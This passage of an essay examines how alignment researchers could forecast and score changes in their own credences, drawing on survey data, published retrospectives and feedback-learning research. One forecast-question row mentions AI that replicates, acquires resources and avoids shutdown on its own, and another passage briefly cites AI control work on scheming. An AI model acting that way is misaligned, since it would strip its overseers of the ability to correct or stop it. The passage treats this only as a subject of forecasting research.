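- all the forecasters reason perfectly, care only about their average payment, and know this about one another;
- they would all agree if they had the same information;
- their private information is independent once the truth is fixed;
- different information always leads to a different credence, so that others can work out what a forecaster knew from the number she reported;
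- nobody's information is almost worthless or almost decisive.

Alignment researchers would not meet several of these conditions. They read the same papers, so their information overlaps, and many of their disagreements would remain even if they pooled everything they know. The market also has an equilibrium in which everyone repeats the same number. Nobody would earn anything that way, so it is less attractive than honest reporting, but it is still possible.

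There is little evidence from practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which correctly predicted 75% of the results. The replications took so long that the organizers paid the traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so the market's success doesn't show that they would have been as accurate if they had known prices would determine their payment. The same review compares a market that settles on its own price to a bubble. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money version in which a random draw picks the winners, with odds set by the final price. The paper argues that participants could come to share what they know and trade as if the truth would settle the market, though part of this argument is informal.

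*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) considers using Srinivasan and colleagues' market for a related problem. Its concerns include the assumptions that traders share a common prior and don't care how the question turns out. It also notes that the last trader has great power, because that trader's report determines what everyone else earns. A researcher who settles her own self-forecast has the same power over her own score. The market pays its last forecasters a flat fee, so they gain nothing by misreporting. The researcher can put herself in a similar position by making sure that no grant, job or reputation depends on her score.

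## What alignment researchers have written down, and how it came out

Many alignment researchers have published their credences, and a few have also published how they would expect events to change them. None of the records below includes both a dated forecast of someone's own credence and the credence they held on that date. Some are retrospectives, in which people explain why they changed their minds. Others are forecasts of events, a few with a rule for how each result should change the forecaster's view. Nearly all are about how dangerous AI is or when advanced AI will arrive, and very few are about a conceptual question like the one about debate.

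### Carlsmith's 5%

In 2021, Carlsmith put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability that the relevant systems would exist by then at 65%. He had forecast his own future view without noticing, because these estimates, which he soon revised, implied that he would put the risk at about 8% once such systems existed.

He then raised his estimate from 5% to above 10%, so he must have come to think advanced AI systems more dangerous. News that they were coming can't fully explain the increase, because even certainty that people would build them would have raised his estimate only to 7.7%. If he still saw a 65% chance of people building them, he must have put the risk from them, if built, above 15%, about twice what he had implied before.

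Carlsmith wishes he had asked himself in 2021 whether he expected to become more or less worried. He thinks his 5% estimate suggested that the arguments for catastrophe would probably look confused as evidence arrived, and he would be able to relax. He isn't sure he would have agreed with that prediction if asked.

Carlsmith noticed a similar mistake on another subject. In 2022 a friend remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and Carlsmith didn't doubt it. The next April he read a paper about 25 AI agents that lived in a simulated environment and held a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that he was in a simulation. He would have given a very high probability to seeing something like this, so it should hardly have affected him. A written trigger might have exposed the problem in advance, because he would have had to state how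 much such a paper should change his mind.

Carlsmith thinks it "best to just say oops" about the 5%, and he warns against defending an old number for the sake of consistency. Someone who once gave catastrophe a one in five million chance may now feel that 20% is right, but hold back because the old number implied that he would almost certainly never reach 20%. Carlsmith thinks the old number may have been far too low, and that it probably never came with a proper distribution over future estimates. A researcher who writes a self-forecast has such a distribution, so she has one more thing to be consistent with. She can keep the forecast from influencing her by sealing it until she has reported her new credence, but if she publishes it, other people may remind her of it.

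Carlsmith thinks embarrassment, group loyalty and status do more than respect for old estimates to stop people changing their minds. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might also explain why the original 5% was so low. The reader noted that Carlsmith's views later moved in the same direction as the prevailing mood, as did those of Ajeya Cotra, who had made a well-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra attributed her changes largely to more thought and discussion. The mood could also have shifted for good reasons, so the shared direction is weak evidence of social pressure.

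### Predictions with rules for updating

Carlsmith's essay prompted another writer to try the exercise on a list of topics. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a blog post from October 2023, lists what is uncertain about each topic, what the author expects, and what would violate that expectation. Most of the violations come with a note on how much they should change the author's mind.

The post's probabilities are forecasts of events. Its rules for updating resemble triggers, but the author describes most of them with phrases like "medium update" and gives no starting credence in catastrophe, so nobody could check whether a change in that credence was the right size. Five of the forecasts can be compared with what happened by the end of 2024.

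| Forecast | Probability | Planned effect on the author's views | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopt a policy linking safeguards to how dangerous their models become | 70% | If not, a medium increase in worry | Yes: OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 |
| A notable advance within six months in supervising AI on work that people can't easily check | 75% | None stated for this forecast alone | Arguably yes |
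| Misuse of AI causes concrete damage, such as a cyberattack costing over $100,000 | 65% | None stated | Yes: fraudsters used a deepfake video call to take about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup |
| Misuse of AI causes hundreds of deaths or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage | 10% | If so, more confidence that advanced AI is near | No known case |
| Significant AI interference in the US elections, and people know about it | 65% | Little, unless it leads to new policy or research | Debatable |

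The author's example of an advance in supervision was a debate method that improved on earlier ones by more than 5%. In February 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after watching two AI systems debate, compared with 60% without help. That probably qualifies, though it depends on which earlier method is used for comparison.

The first four forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.07, while giving 50% to everything would score 0.25. The election forecast is harder to score because people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI-generated propaganda and a New Hampshire robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice were "significant". The average for all five forecasts is 0.08 if they were and 0.14 if they weren't.

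In the comments, the author also gave a more than 40% chance that a system at AI Safety Level 3 would arrive in 2024. The author took this level, a category in Anthropic's safety policy, to mean low-level autonomy. Anthropic first applied the level's safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because the model might help people make weapons. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to cross the threshold. Judged by Anthropic's decision, the forecast failed, but another judge using a different test might have chosen a different date.

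The post's rules for updating mostly cover surprises. Suppose the author would have become seven points more confident of catastrophe if the two companies hadn't both adopted policies. Since the author gave a 70% chance that both would, seeing them do so should have lowered that confidence by three points. The author expected mostly good signs from the companies and from alignment research, and thought that a surprise in government policy would more likely be bad. These expectations are consistent if each piece of expected good news has a small effect and the rarer bad news has a large one. But someone who followed only the rules for surprises would stay just as worried after a year that went as expected, when they should have become slightly less worried.

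One change of mind came from something that wasn't on the list. The author had cited an estimate that language models would significantly help people create biological weapons within two or three years. A reader objected that attackers might lack more than knowledge of laboratory procedures, and linked to a paper arguing this. The author skimmed it and became much less certain. The list included events that might change the author's view of misuse, but this change came from an argument, which is what conceptual researchers should most expect to change their minds.

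The author worried that the exercise might make it harder to update properly later, because it is difficult to know in advance what an event will mean. Election interference might seem unimportant in 2023 but turn out to be revealing because of how it happened. This is a good reason to treat the number in a trigger as a forecast to compare with one's reaction, not as a promise to react that way. The author hasn't updated the post with a score or a record of how each result changed their views, so readers can't tell from it whether the worry was justified.

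### A doctoral student's retrospective

A reader of Erik Jenner's retrospective, *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years*, called almost all the changes predictable. Jenner ranked research experience first among the causes, followed by reading, conversations with people in Berkeley, and further thought. Some of his views changed because nothing surprising happened. For example, he came to expect advanced AI slightly sooner, mostly because progress had continued and GPT-4 had impressed him about as much as he expected.

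Several of his changes offset each other. He became less worried that early advanced AI systems would scheme against people, partly because Redwood Research's work on AI control persuaded him that scheming successfully would be hard. But he also became more aware of other dangers, such as companies failing to take even simple precautions, so he was not much more optimistic overall. If he had forecast only his overall credence in catastrophe, a forecast of no change might have scored well even though his reasons had changed a great deal. Researchers who want to learn from their changes of mind therefore need to forecast the parts of a question as well as the whole.

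The reader who found the changes predictable thought they all suited someone who wanted to believe in working with others on projects that might help a little. Jenner had become less excited about big theoretical ideas and more interested in small steps, and he now saw many possible outcomes between utopia and extinction. He replied that he was motivated mainly by enjoying research, and that his new views hadn't made his work more enjoyable. But he admitted that he seemed to have copied some of his earlier views from the people around him. He had taken it as common wisdom that AI would bring either utopia or everyone's death, and was very surprised to read an argument by Paul Christiano against the second half of that claim. So social influence may explain his earlier views as much as his later ones.

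Jenner quoted something he had written 18 months earlier, so he didn't have to rely entirely on memory. He had written that if things went well, people would at some point basically have a plan for aligning AI and would only need to solve many specific technical problems. He now found this a strange way to think about alignment. The old text is good evidence of what he believed then, but it doesn't show whether he expected to change his mind.

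In the comments, Jenner also forecast when AI would be able to turn most GitHub issues (reported problems or requests in a software project) into correct code changes, including work that would take a developer a few days. He gave this a 25% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028. The 2026 forecast now looks too cautious or close to it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have an even chance of completing software tasks that would take a person years or decades, if the results were easy and cheap to check. Many GitHub issues are harder to check than that. Jenner's forecast will help show how well he understood AI progress, but he gave no rule for how the result should change his view of the danger.

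### Asking skeptics and worriers what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has come closer to collecting self-forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project the institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The 11 skeptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe beginning by 2100, either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

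The participants argued for eight weeks on an online forum and in one-to-one calls, most of which had a moderator. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They and the organizers produced about 250 ideas for questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and might change people's minds about the danger. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 questions on which participants spent about ten minutes each, and four on which they spent about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their credence in catastrophe would be if it happened.

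By the end, participants could summarize the other side's arguments well, but few had changed their estimates much. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI, which had grown since the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of a question discussed in the debate, how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose. The project therefore provides little evidence about how far argument alone can change people's views.

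*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found more changes of mind among scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. These answers relied on memory and covered changes of any size, so they don't show that views on AI are unusually hard to change.

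The participants' answers to the conditional questions have the form of triggers. The table gives each group's median answers to four of the questions. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they needn't average out to the group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Credence in catastrophe if it happens | Credence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
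| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the danger has halved | Worried | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| | Skeptical | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives at least 5% to extinction from AI | Worried | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| | Skeptical | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown on its own | Worried | 25% | 25% | 23% |
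| | Skeptical | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree that a theoretical solution should work | Worried | 5% | 2% | 24% |
| | Skeptical | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the numbers in the last column from participants' other answers instead of asking for them. In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show a dangerous ability, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe will be 28%. Her credence if it doesn't must then be 15.7%, because only that number makes the weighted average 20%. This method forces the answers to obey conservation of expected evidence, so they can't show whether participants would have obeyed it unaided. They also can't show whether Alice would fall to 15.7% after a year in which AI showed no such ability.

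Apart from questions with a later deadline, the most informative question for each group was whether people it already agreed with would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a change of mind by people one trusts would signal important new information. This is sensible, but a trigger of this kind doesn't help identify that information. If the researcher writes "I will be at 20% if my colleagues lose faith in debate", she still has to ask what would make them lose faith.

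The theoretical solution is the event in the table that most resembles a result of conceptual research. Both groups gave it a 5% chance, but it would lower the median worried participant's forecast to 2% and leave the median skeptic's unchanged. This difference may be partly due to the rule for settling the question, which relied on a panel chosen by the worried side. It is also consistent with the skeptics giving less weight to long theoretical arguments and more to demonstrations of dangerous behavior. The skeptics also had little room to fall below 0.1%.

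Participants didn't expect any one question to teach them much about the danger by 2030. The median worried participant's best question was about 5% as informative as being told for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and the median skeptic's was about 10% as informative. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a worried participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and would raise it to 29.7% if the event didn't happen. Her expected movement from that question is about 0.009, less than half of what the researcher expects from a year's work on debate.

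The question about AI replicating and avoiding shutdown was one of the best for bringing the two sides together, but for the median pair of opponents it would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points on average. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that this is unsurprising, because two people who expected the answer to one question to bring them together would probably disagree less already. An exception is when they disagree mainly about what the answer will be. For example, two people might both think explosive economic growth would make catastrophe likely, but one gives such growth a 1% chance and the other 44%.

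These conditional answers are self-forecasts only if participants will react to the events as they now imagine. Nobody asked them at the start how much they expected their views to change over the eight weeks, a forecast that would have been easy to score in June 2023. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a later pilot with the same institute, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted the effects of AI under several hypothetical developments. Its questions were also conditional, but they were about the world rather than the forecasters' own later opinions.

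### Repeated forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Some newer projects ask the same people the same question more than once, which records changes in their views without relying on memory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025, participants judged how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. They answered again in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers.

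| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The average answer rose, but that doesn't prove they could have predicted the rise. They all answered the same question and had seen much of the same news, so their answers are closer to one test of drift than to 264.

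Panelists in the 2026 survey also estimated how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, meaning a system that outperforms top professionals across nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave 80%, and 2050 as the likely date if it happened. This is close to a self-forecast for a group, but panelists weren't asked what they themselves would think in a particular year. Such questions are also easy to misread, and the institute revised its earlier presentation of the survey after readers found an error connected with such wording.

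Individual researchers have changed their estimates repeatedly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) collected the dates at which well-known forecasters expected AGI. Most moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, and most of those who changed in 2025 moved to later ones. Everyone who changed between January and April 2026 moved to earlier dates. The author had to combine different definitions of AGI and estimate some of the ranges, so only the broad pattern is reliable. The dates alone don't show whether these reversals were a sound response to changing news or the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found among volunteer forecasters.

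The visualization's creator took the pattern as evidence that he should change his own estimate immediately. That would make sense if the earlier changes showed a lasting tendency to update too slowly, but the reversals make it hard to know which way to change the estimate.

Redwood Research's post reports that in 2026 its author raised their estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The author calls these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", so some of the difference may be noise, which a second answer a few days later could measure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, plans to publish its estimates regularly. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence because of better models and evidence. A long series of these updates would let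 readers measure how the estimates changed, but it wouldn't show what change the forecasters had expected.

### The missing half of each record

| Record | Kind | Written beforehand | Written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Retrospective on an implied self-forecast | Two probabilities, which implied a third | That he more than doubled the 5% |
| *Some of my predictable updates on AI* | Event forecasts with rules for updating | Probabilities, and mostly verbal rules | No score or later credence |
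| *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years* | Retrospective | Some notes on his views, but no forecast of change | The changes, mostly without numbers |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Event forecasts with numerical rules for updating | Credence in catastrophe if each event happens | Credence after eight weeks, with most events still to be settled |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 survey | Repeated event forecast | Answers in 2025 | Answers in 2026 |

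The 2023 project recorded how people expected particular events to change their minds, but most of those answers can't be checked against their real reactions until 2030. The 2026 survey recorded how people's answers changed, but nobody had asked them in 2025 what they expected to answer nine months later. That one extra question would have produced 264 self-forecasts to score against the 2026 answers.

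## How slowly the feedback arrives, and ways to speed it up

A researcher who forecasts her own views a year ahead waits a year for her first results, and much longer to collect enough of them to distinguish a drift in her views from chance. Forecasting a month or an hour ahead brings results sooner, but it helps her find a drift only if she also learns faster.

### How many forecasts it takes to find a drift

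Suppose she forecasts her credence in ten claims a year, all worded so that a higher credence means more optimism about alignment. Without a common direction, growing optimism would raise some credences and lower others, and these changes would offset each other in the average. She makes the same forecast for each claim as for debate, with a 25% chance of a 20-point rise and a 25% chance of a 20-point fall. Her revisions then have a standard deviation of about 14 points.

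The average of n independent revisions has a standard error of 14/√n points. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts the average as a drift if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If her true drift were exactly that large, she would miss it half the time, because her average would fall short as often as not. To catch it 80% of the time, she needs a margin of another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives:

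n = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ drift)²

| Average drift per year | Independent forecasts needed | Time at ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 | Under 2 years |
| 5 points | 63 | Over 6 years |
| 3 points | 175 | Over 17 years |
| 2 points | 393 | Over 39 years |

A drift of five points a year is large enough to matter, since it would raise her confidence in a claim from 40% to 65% in five years. After one year and ten forecasts, she would have only about a one in five chance of detecting it. Her average revision would have to be nearly nine points to pass the test, so if she detected the drift that early, she would probably think it was almost twice as large as it was.

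These figures assume that the claims are unrelated. If five of hers are about debate, one theorem could change her view on all five at once. Suppose any two revisions in the same year have a correlation of 0.2. Ten claims then give only as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and she would need nearly 18 years to detect the five-point drift. At that correlation, no number of claims can give more information than five independent ones a year, so she would need over 12 years even if she forecast hundreds. Choosing claims from different subjects would help more.

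Forecasting monthly doesn't help her detect a drift sooner either. A drift of five points a year is about 0.4 points a month, while her typical monthly revision would be about four points, so she would need about 750 monthly forecasts to detect it. At 120 forecasts a year, that again takes over six years.

Seven researchers with ten claims each could collect 70 forecasts in a year. But they would learn the group's average drift rather than each person's, and their revisions would be correlated because they read the same papers.

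She would need less time to show that she predicts her own changes better than a no-change forecast does. If her distributions are right, the scores from the debate example imply that she needs about 32 independent forecasts, which would take just over three years.

### How often philosophers change their minds

Surveys of philosophers give some idea of how much views drift in a conceptual field. Professional philosophers answered the same 30 questions in the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers Surveys. PhilPeople, the website that publishes the comparison, includes separate figures for those who answered both times. Changes are reported as the swing toward an answer, which is how much more that answer gained than the average answer to the same question. This corrects for a format change that made it easier in 2020 to endorse several answers at once.

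| Answer | Share in 2009 | Share in 2020 | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One should not divert a runaway trolley to kill one person and save five | 6.2% | 10.7% | +5.9 |
| The right logic is non-classical | 13.6% | 15.1% | +4.8 |
| There is no free will | 14.8% | 9.5% | −4.0 |
| Abstract objects, such as numbers, exist | 37.1% | 39.5% | +3.9 |
| The mind is physical | 61.1% | 59.3% | −1.2 |
| There is no God | 78.6% | 77.2% | −1.0 |

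Most swings were under two points over eleven years. The largest, on the trolley problem, was about half a point a year, a tenth of the drift in the researcher's example. The share of people who hold a view isn't the same as one person's credence, but the comparison suggests a steady drift of five points a year would be unusual in a settled conceptual field.

The survey's organizers thought the small swings tended to confirm a common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. The swings are weak evidence for that, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a fifth of the respondents had abandoned belief in God and an equal number had acquired it, the swing would have been zero. People who obey conservation of expected evidence should produce small swings even if many change their minds. A swing does set a minimum on how many people changed their answer. Support for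 diverting the trolley fell from 74.8% to 67.4%, so at least 7.4% of the repeat respondents gave up that answer.

The average view in a field can also change because its membership changes. Among comparable departments, belief in a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't depend on experience) rose from 71.1% to 74.8%, but among the people who answered twice it fell from 73.9% to 71.5%. Younger philosophers who had joined since 2009 probably explain part of the difference. A researcher who forecasts the opinion of a panel of colleagues therefore has to consider who will be on the panel as well as what will persuade them.

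### What learning from feedback requires

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying experts' errors and Gary Klein studied their successes, but in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) the two psychologists agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must contain valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and she must have had enough opportunity to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A nurse on a ward for newborns can learn to recognize an infection early because it produces signs she can observe and the infant's condition soon shows whether she was right. Someone who predicts share prices or distant political events can become very confident over years of experience without becoming skilled.

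A researcher knows how long she has studied a claim, how many serious objections she hasn't read, and whom she will be working with, all of which could plausibly help her predict how far her view will move. None of the public records is long enough to show how well these cues predict anyone's revisions.

Yearly self-forecasts do badly on the other conditions. Ten results a year is very little practice, and each arrives long after she has forgotten what she was thinking. The results are also ambiguous. If she moves from 40% to 45%, she may have learned something or just written a slightly different number for the same opinion.

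Kahneman and Klein also describe environments where people learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which hospital patients would develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. A self-forecaster can also bring about what she predicts. If she expects to lose faith in debate, she may start with the skeptics' papers and read them more generously. Sealing her record hides the numbers, but she will probably remember which way she expected to move.

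When cues are weak, simple formulas often predict better than experts, mainly because they are more consistent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas did better in 63 and human judges in 8. After a few years, the researcher could apply a simple formula of her own by basing the width of her forecasts on her past revisions. If those revisions had a standard deviation of eight points, she would use that figure unless she could write down a reason to change it.

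### Learning from the next prediction

A forecaster can sometimes start learning before she knows the outcome. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, imagines a weatherman who estimates each day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday he says 50%, and on Tuesday he says 75%. The conventional way to learn is to wait for Saturday and then correct both estimates. In temporal-difference learning, he treats Tuesday's estimate as a stand-in for the outcome and immediately raises his estimate for days like Monday. In their simplest forms, the two rules are:

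Conventional: correction = a × (outcome − estimate)

Temporal-difference: correction = a × (next estimate − estimate)

Here a is a number between zero and one that sets how fast he learns. If it is 0.2, the temporal-difference rule raises Monday's estimate to 55% on Tuesday. The conventional rule leaves it at 50% until Saturday, then changes it to 60% if it rains or 40% if it doesn't.

Learning from an estimate can be better than learning from the outcome. In Sutton's example, a board game player reaches a new position, which leads to one he knows is bad because he has lost from it 90% of the time. This time he is lucky and wins. If he learns only from the outcome, he will conclude that the new position is a winning one. If he uses his estimate of the position that followed, he will correctly conclude that the new one is probably bad.

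The researcher's belief revision is the difference between her next credence and her present one, so she can use the same method. If her credence in a certain kind of claim usually rises after she reads the literature, she should start higher on the next claim of that kind. She would keep making such corrections until her revisions averaged zero, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

However, a person can follow that rule and still be badly wrong. Suppose the researcher gives 40% to every claim and never changes her mind. Her revisions are all zero, so the method gives her nothing to correct, even if only one claim in ten is true. Sutton's sequences avoid this because each ends in a real outcome. The outcome corrects the last estimate, and over many sequences that correction spreads back to the earlier ones. The player can learn from reaching the bad position only because he has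 often lost from it before.

The debate claim may never be settled, so the researcher should also forecast some related claims that will be. She could forecast whether a newly proposed debate protocol will survive scrutiny, or whether debate will outperform a single AI adviser in a planned experiment. If she turns out to be too confident in elegant protocols in these cases, she has reason to suspect that she makes the same error on claims nobody can check.

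### Forecasting an hour ahead

An hour of hard thinking about an unfamiliar claim might change her view as much as a year of occasional reading about a familiar one. Suppose she spent an hour each working day on a new, unrelated claim, and her revisions had the same 14-point standard deviation and five-point drift as her yearly ones. She would have 63 results in about three months. This would save time because she would learn more per day, and she would gain nothing by just checking the debate claim every hour.

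She could also read a paper's abstract and forecast what her credence will be when she finishes the paper. She could do the same before talking to a skeptic. When she sends a draft to a mentor, she could write down the objection she expects and how much the comments will change her credence. If she finds the expected objection convincing, she should lower her credence before sending the draft. An objection she didn't expect is more useful, because it shows her within days what she overlooked.

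One reader of *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* rates feedback by its speed, noise and richness. He considers event forecasting slow and not very informative, though not very noisy either, and suggests that forecasters write out their reasoning so that they can check all of it when the result arrives. When a researcher forecasts how a mentor's comments will change her view, the feedback is fast and informative. But noise is a bigger problem than in event forecasting, because one set of comments may move her credence no more than her answers would vary without them. She will also remember her forecast an hour later, and may be tempted to make it come true.

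In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 volunteers, including quick and slower judgments by the same people. Careful judgments are expensive to collect, so they wanted to know whether an algorithm could predict them from people's first answers. Some volunteers estimated quantities without looking anything up, for instance whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it during the next minute, then again during the three minutes after that. Others judged whether statements by American politicians were true, using a search engine and up to eight minutes in total.

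People's fast answers were often 50%, and with more time they became more confident in one direction or the other. Someone whose fast answer is 50% is therefore likely to change it, but the direction is unclear, so she should forecast her later view with a wide distribution centered on 50%.

Evans and colleagues found their dataset less useful than they had hoped, and they warn that it has serious limitations. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they expected. They could hardly distinguish differences between people from noise, so an algorithm couldn't learn much about how a particular person's mind changes. They also didn't ask participants to predict their own slower answers. The project's web page, Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, lists the app as discontinued. The app's games included one on evaluating machine learning papers, a topic closer to research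 than whales or politics.

### Nine failed plans

Fast feedback doesn't guarantee that people will learn from it. Raymond Arnold, who wrote *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, gave three junior alignment researchers levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally discover its rules by moving things around, but Arnold asked the researchers to write a complete plan, with a probability for each step, before touching anything. All three thought their level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. They admitted they wouldn't normally find the assumption likely, but gave it a probability of about 70% and carried out the plan.

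The plans failed. Each researcher then found another doubtful assumption, gave it about a 70% chance, and failed again. After three attempts each, all nine predictions had been wrong, and the only sign of learning was one researcher lowering his estimate to 60%. If the probabilities had been right and the attempts independent, the chance of nine failures would have been about one in 40,000. The attempts weren't independent, since each person was working on a single level, but even if each person's three attempts count as one, the chance is under 3%.

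These forecasts were about a game, not the forecasters' own views, and came from only three people. But a conceptual researcher could easily make the same mistake, which the puzzle exposed within minutes. If she thinks alignment is hopeless unless safety arguments break into stable pieces, she may start to believe that they do because the alternative is so discouraging.

Arnold repeated the exercise with a group that included more experienced and more pessimistic people, and thought this group did better overall. One person solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability of success. A third gave about 50% to each of three attempts and expected to be surprised, but made kinds of mistakes they hadn't imagined. This participant came away doubting whether long-term planning works at all.

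### What a short loop stops measuring

Some causes of a changed mind take months to act. In an hour, a researcher can find a flaw in a familiar argument, but she can't absorb the opinions of a new group of colleagues, forget why she rejected an objection, or learn of a theorem that nobody has proved yet. Her hourly forecasts could be excellent while her views drifted five points a year for reasons she couldn't detect in any single hour.

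A short loop also can't show whether a change lasts. Suppose a paper moves her from 40% to 55% by the evening, but a week later she is back down to 45%. If she had forecast 55% for that evening, she would get a perfect score for predicting her first impression. She can partly correct for this by forecasting her view that evening, a week later and a year later. Comparing the results would show how much of her quick reactions usually survives, though the last result would take a year to arrive.

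Kahneman and Klein warn that practice at one task can make people overconfident at a neighboring one. Financial analysts and psychotherapists get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, which supports their confidence, but the feedback on their long-term failures is too delayed, sparse and ambiguous to keep that confidence in check. A researcher who learned to predict how a paper would change her view might trust her forecasts for a year ahead too much.

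Arnold lists similar difficulties in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, where he writes that the available feedback on thinking is either quick and reliable but only loosely connected to what matters, or very slow and determined mostly by chance. He proposes a series of exercises that starts with physics puzzles and works toward vaguer problems, while participants work backward from the difficulties in their own jobs. In his more expensive version, a large group would solve hard problems from several unrelated fields in random order and record predictions about whether each approach would succeed. If people who met a problem late in the program did better on it than those who met it early, they would have learned something general.

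### Can feedback come too early?

Arnold thinks feedback should come first because bad feedback makes things hard. He predicted that people could learn to think better, even about confusing subjects, by inventing better feedback and practicing with it.

A commenter objected that this suits engineering, where people know their goal and can measure how close they are. In a young science, the hard part is finding the right question. When Darwin boarded the *Beagle*, he assumed, like almost all naturalists, that species were permanent. He tested himself along the way, for example by predicting rock formations before he reached them. But the commenter couldn't see what feedback would have led him to the idea that species change, because Darwin wasn't considering it.

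The commenter also thought that emphasizing feedback could do harm. Early scientific work may require someone to stay confused for years about something she can't yet explain to others. If she has to show measurable progress, she may give up the subject or replace her real question with a more precise one that misses the point. The commenter thought alignment was at this early stage, because researchers have no agreed definitions of intelligence, agency or deception. A second reader thought that people who practice with fast feedback usually choose trivial problems, and get better mainly at other trivial problems. This reader admitted one counterexample, Michael Faraday, who had excellent feedback from his experiments and was also excellent at finding new questions.

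Arnold replied that he was proposing a way to train researchers, not a standard for choosing their research. He thinks the harm the commenter feared is already happening, because many people choose machine learning experiments with clear results over the harder problems. The alternative he sees is for many people to follow their curiosity for years and hope that some turn out to have good judgment. He agreed that physics puzzles were inadequate, and said he would probably give up if he had nothing much better after six months.

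His *Rationality Research Report* (2024) describes his progress six months later, after six weeks of full exploration. He had needed 40 hours over two weeks to get noticeably better at the physics puzzles, and he found such practice exhausting. He was now more interested in skills people could pick up in about a week, taught through three-hour problems in fields as different as possible. He thought the existing demonstrations that training transfers between fields were weak. He also worried about teaching to his own test, and wanted other people to write problems he had never seen. His bold prediction was still a hypothesis, but six weeks of work could hardly have refuted it.

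The objection applies to self-forecasts because the researcher has to fix the wording of a claim for a year, and her best work that year might be discovering that the claim is confused. She can allow for this by adding a forecast that she will no longer think the claim is worth asking about, perhaps at 15%, and writing down what is wrong with it if that happens. Darwin could have forecast how confident he would be that species are permanent, but only if someone had prompted him to list that claim. Writing a forecast takes an hour or so, which leaves her the rest of the year to work through her confusion. Forecasting would harm her research if she chose topics so that her forecasts came due sooner.

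### When AI supplies the proof

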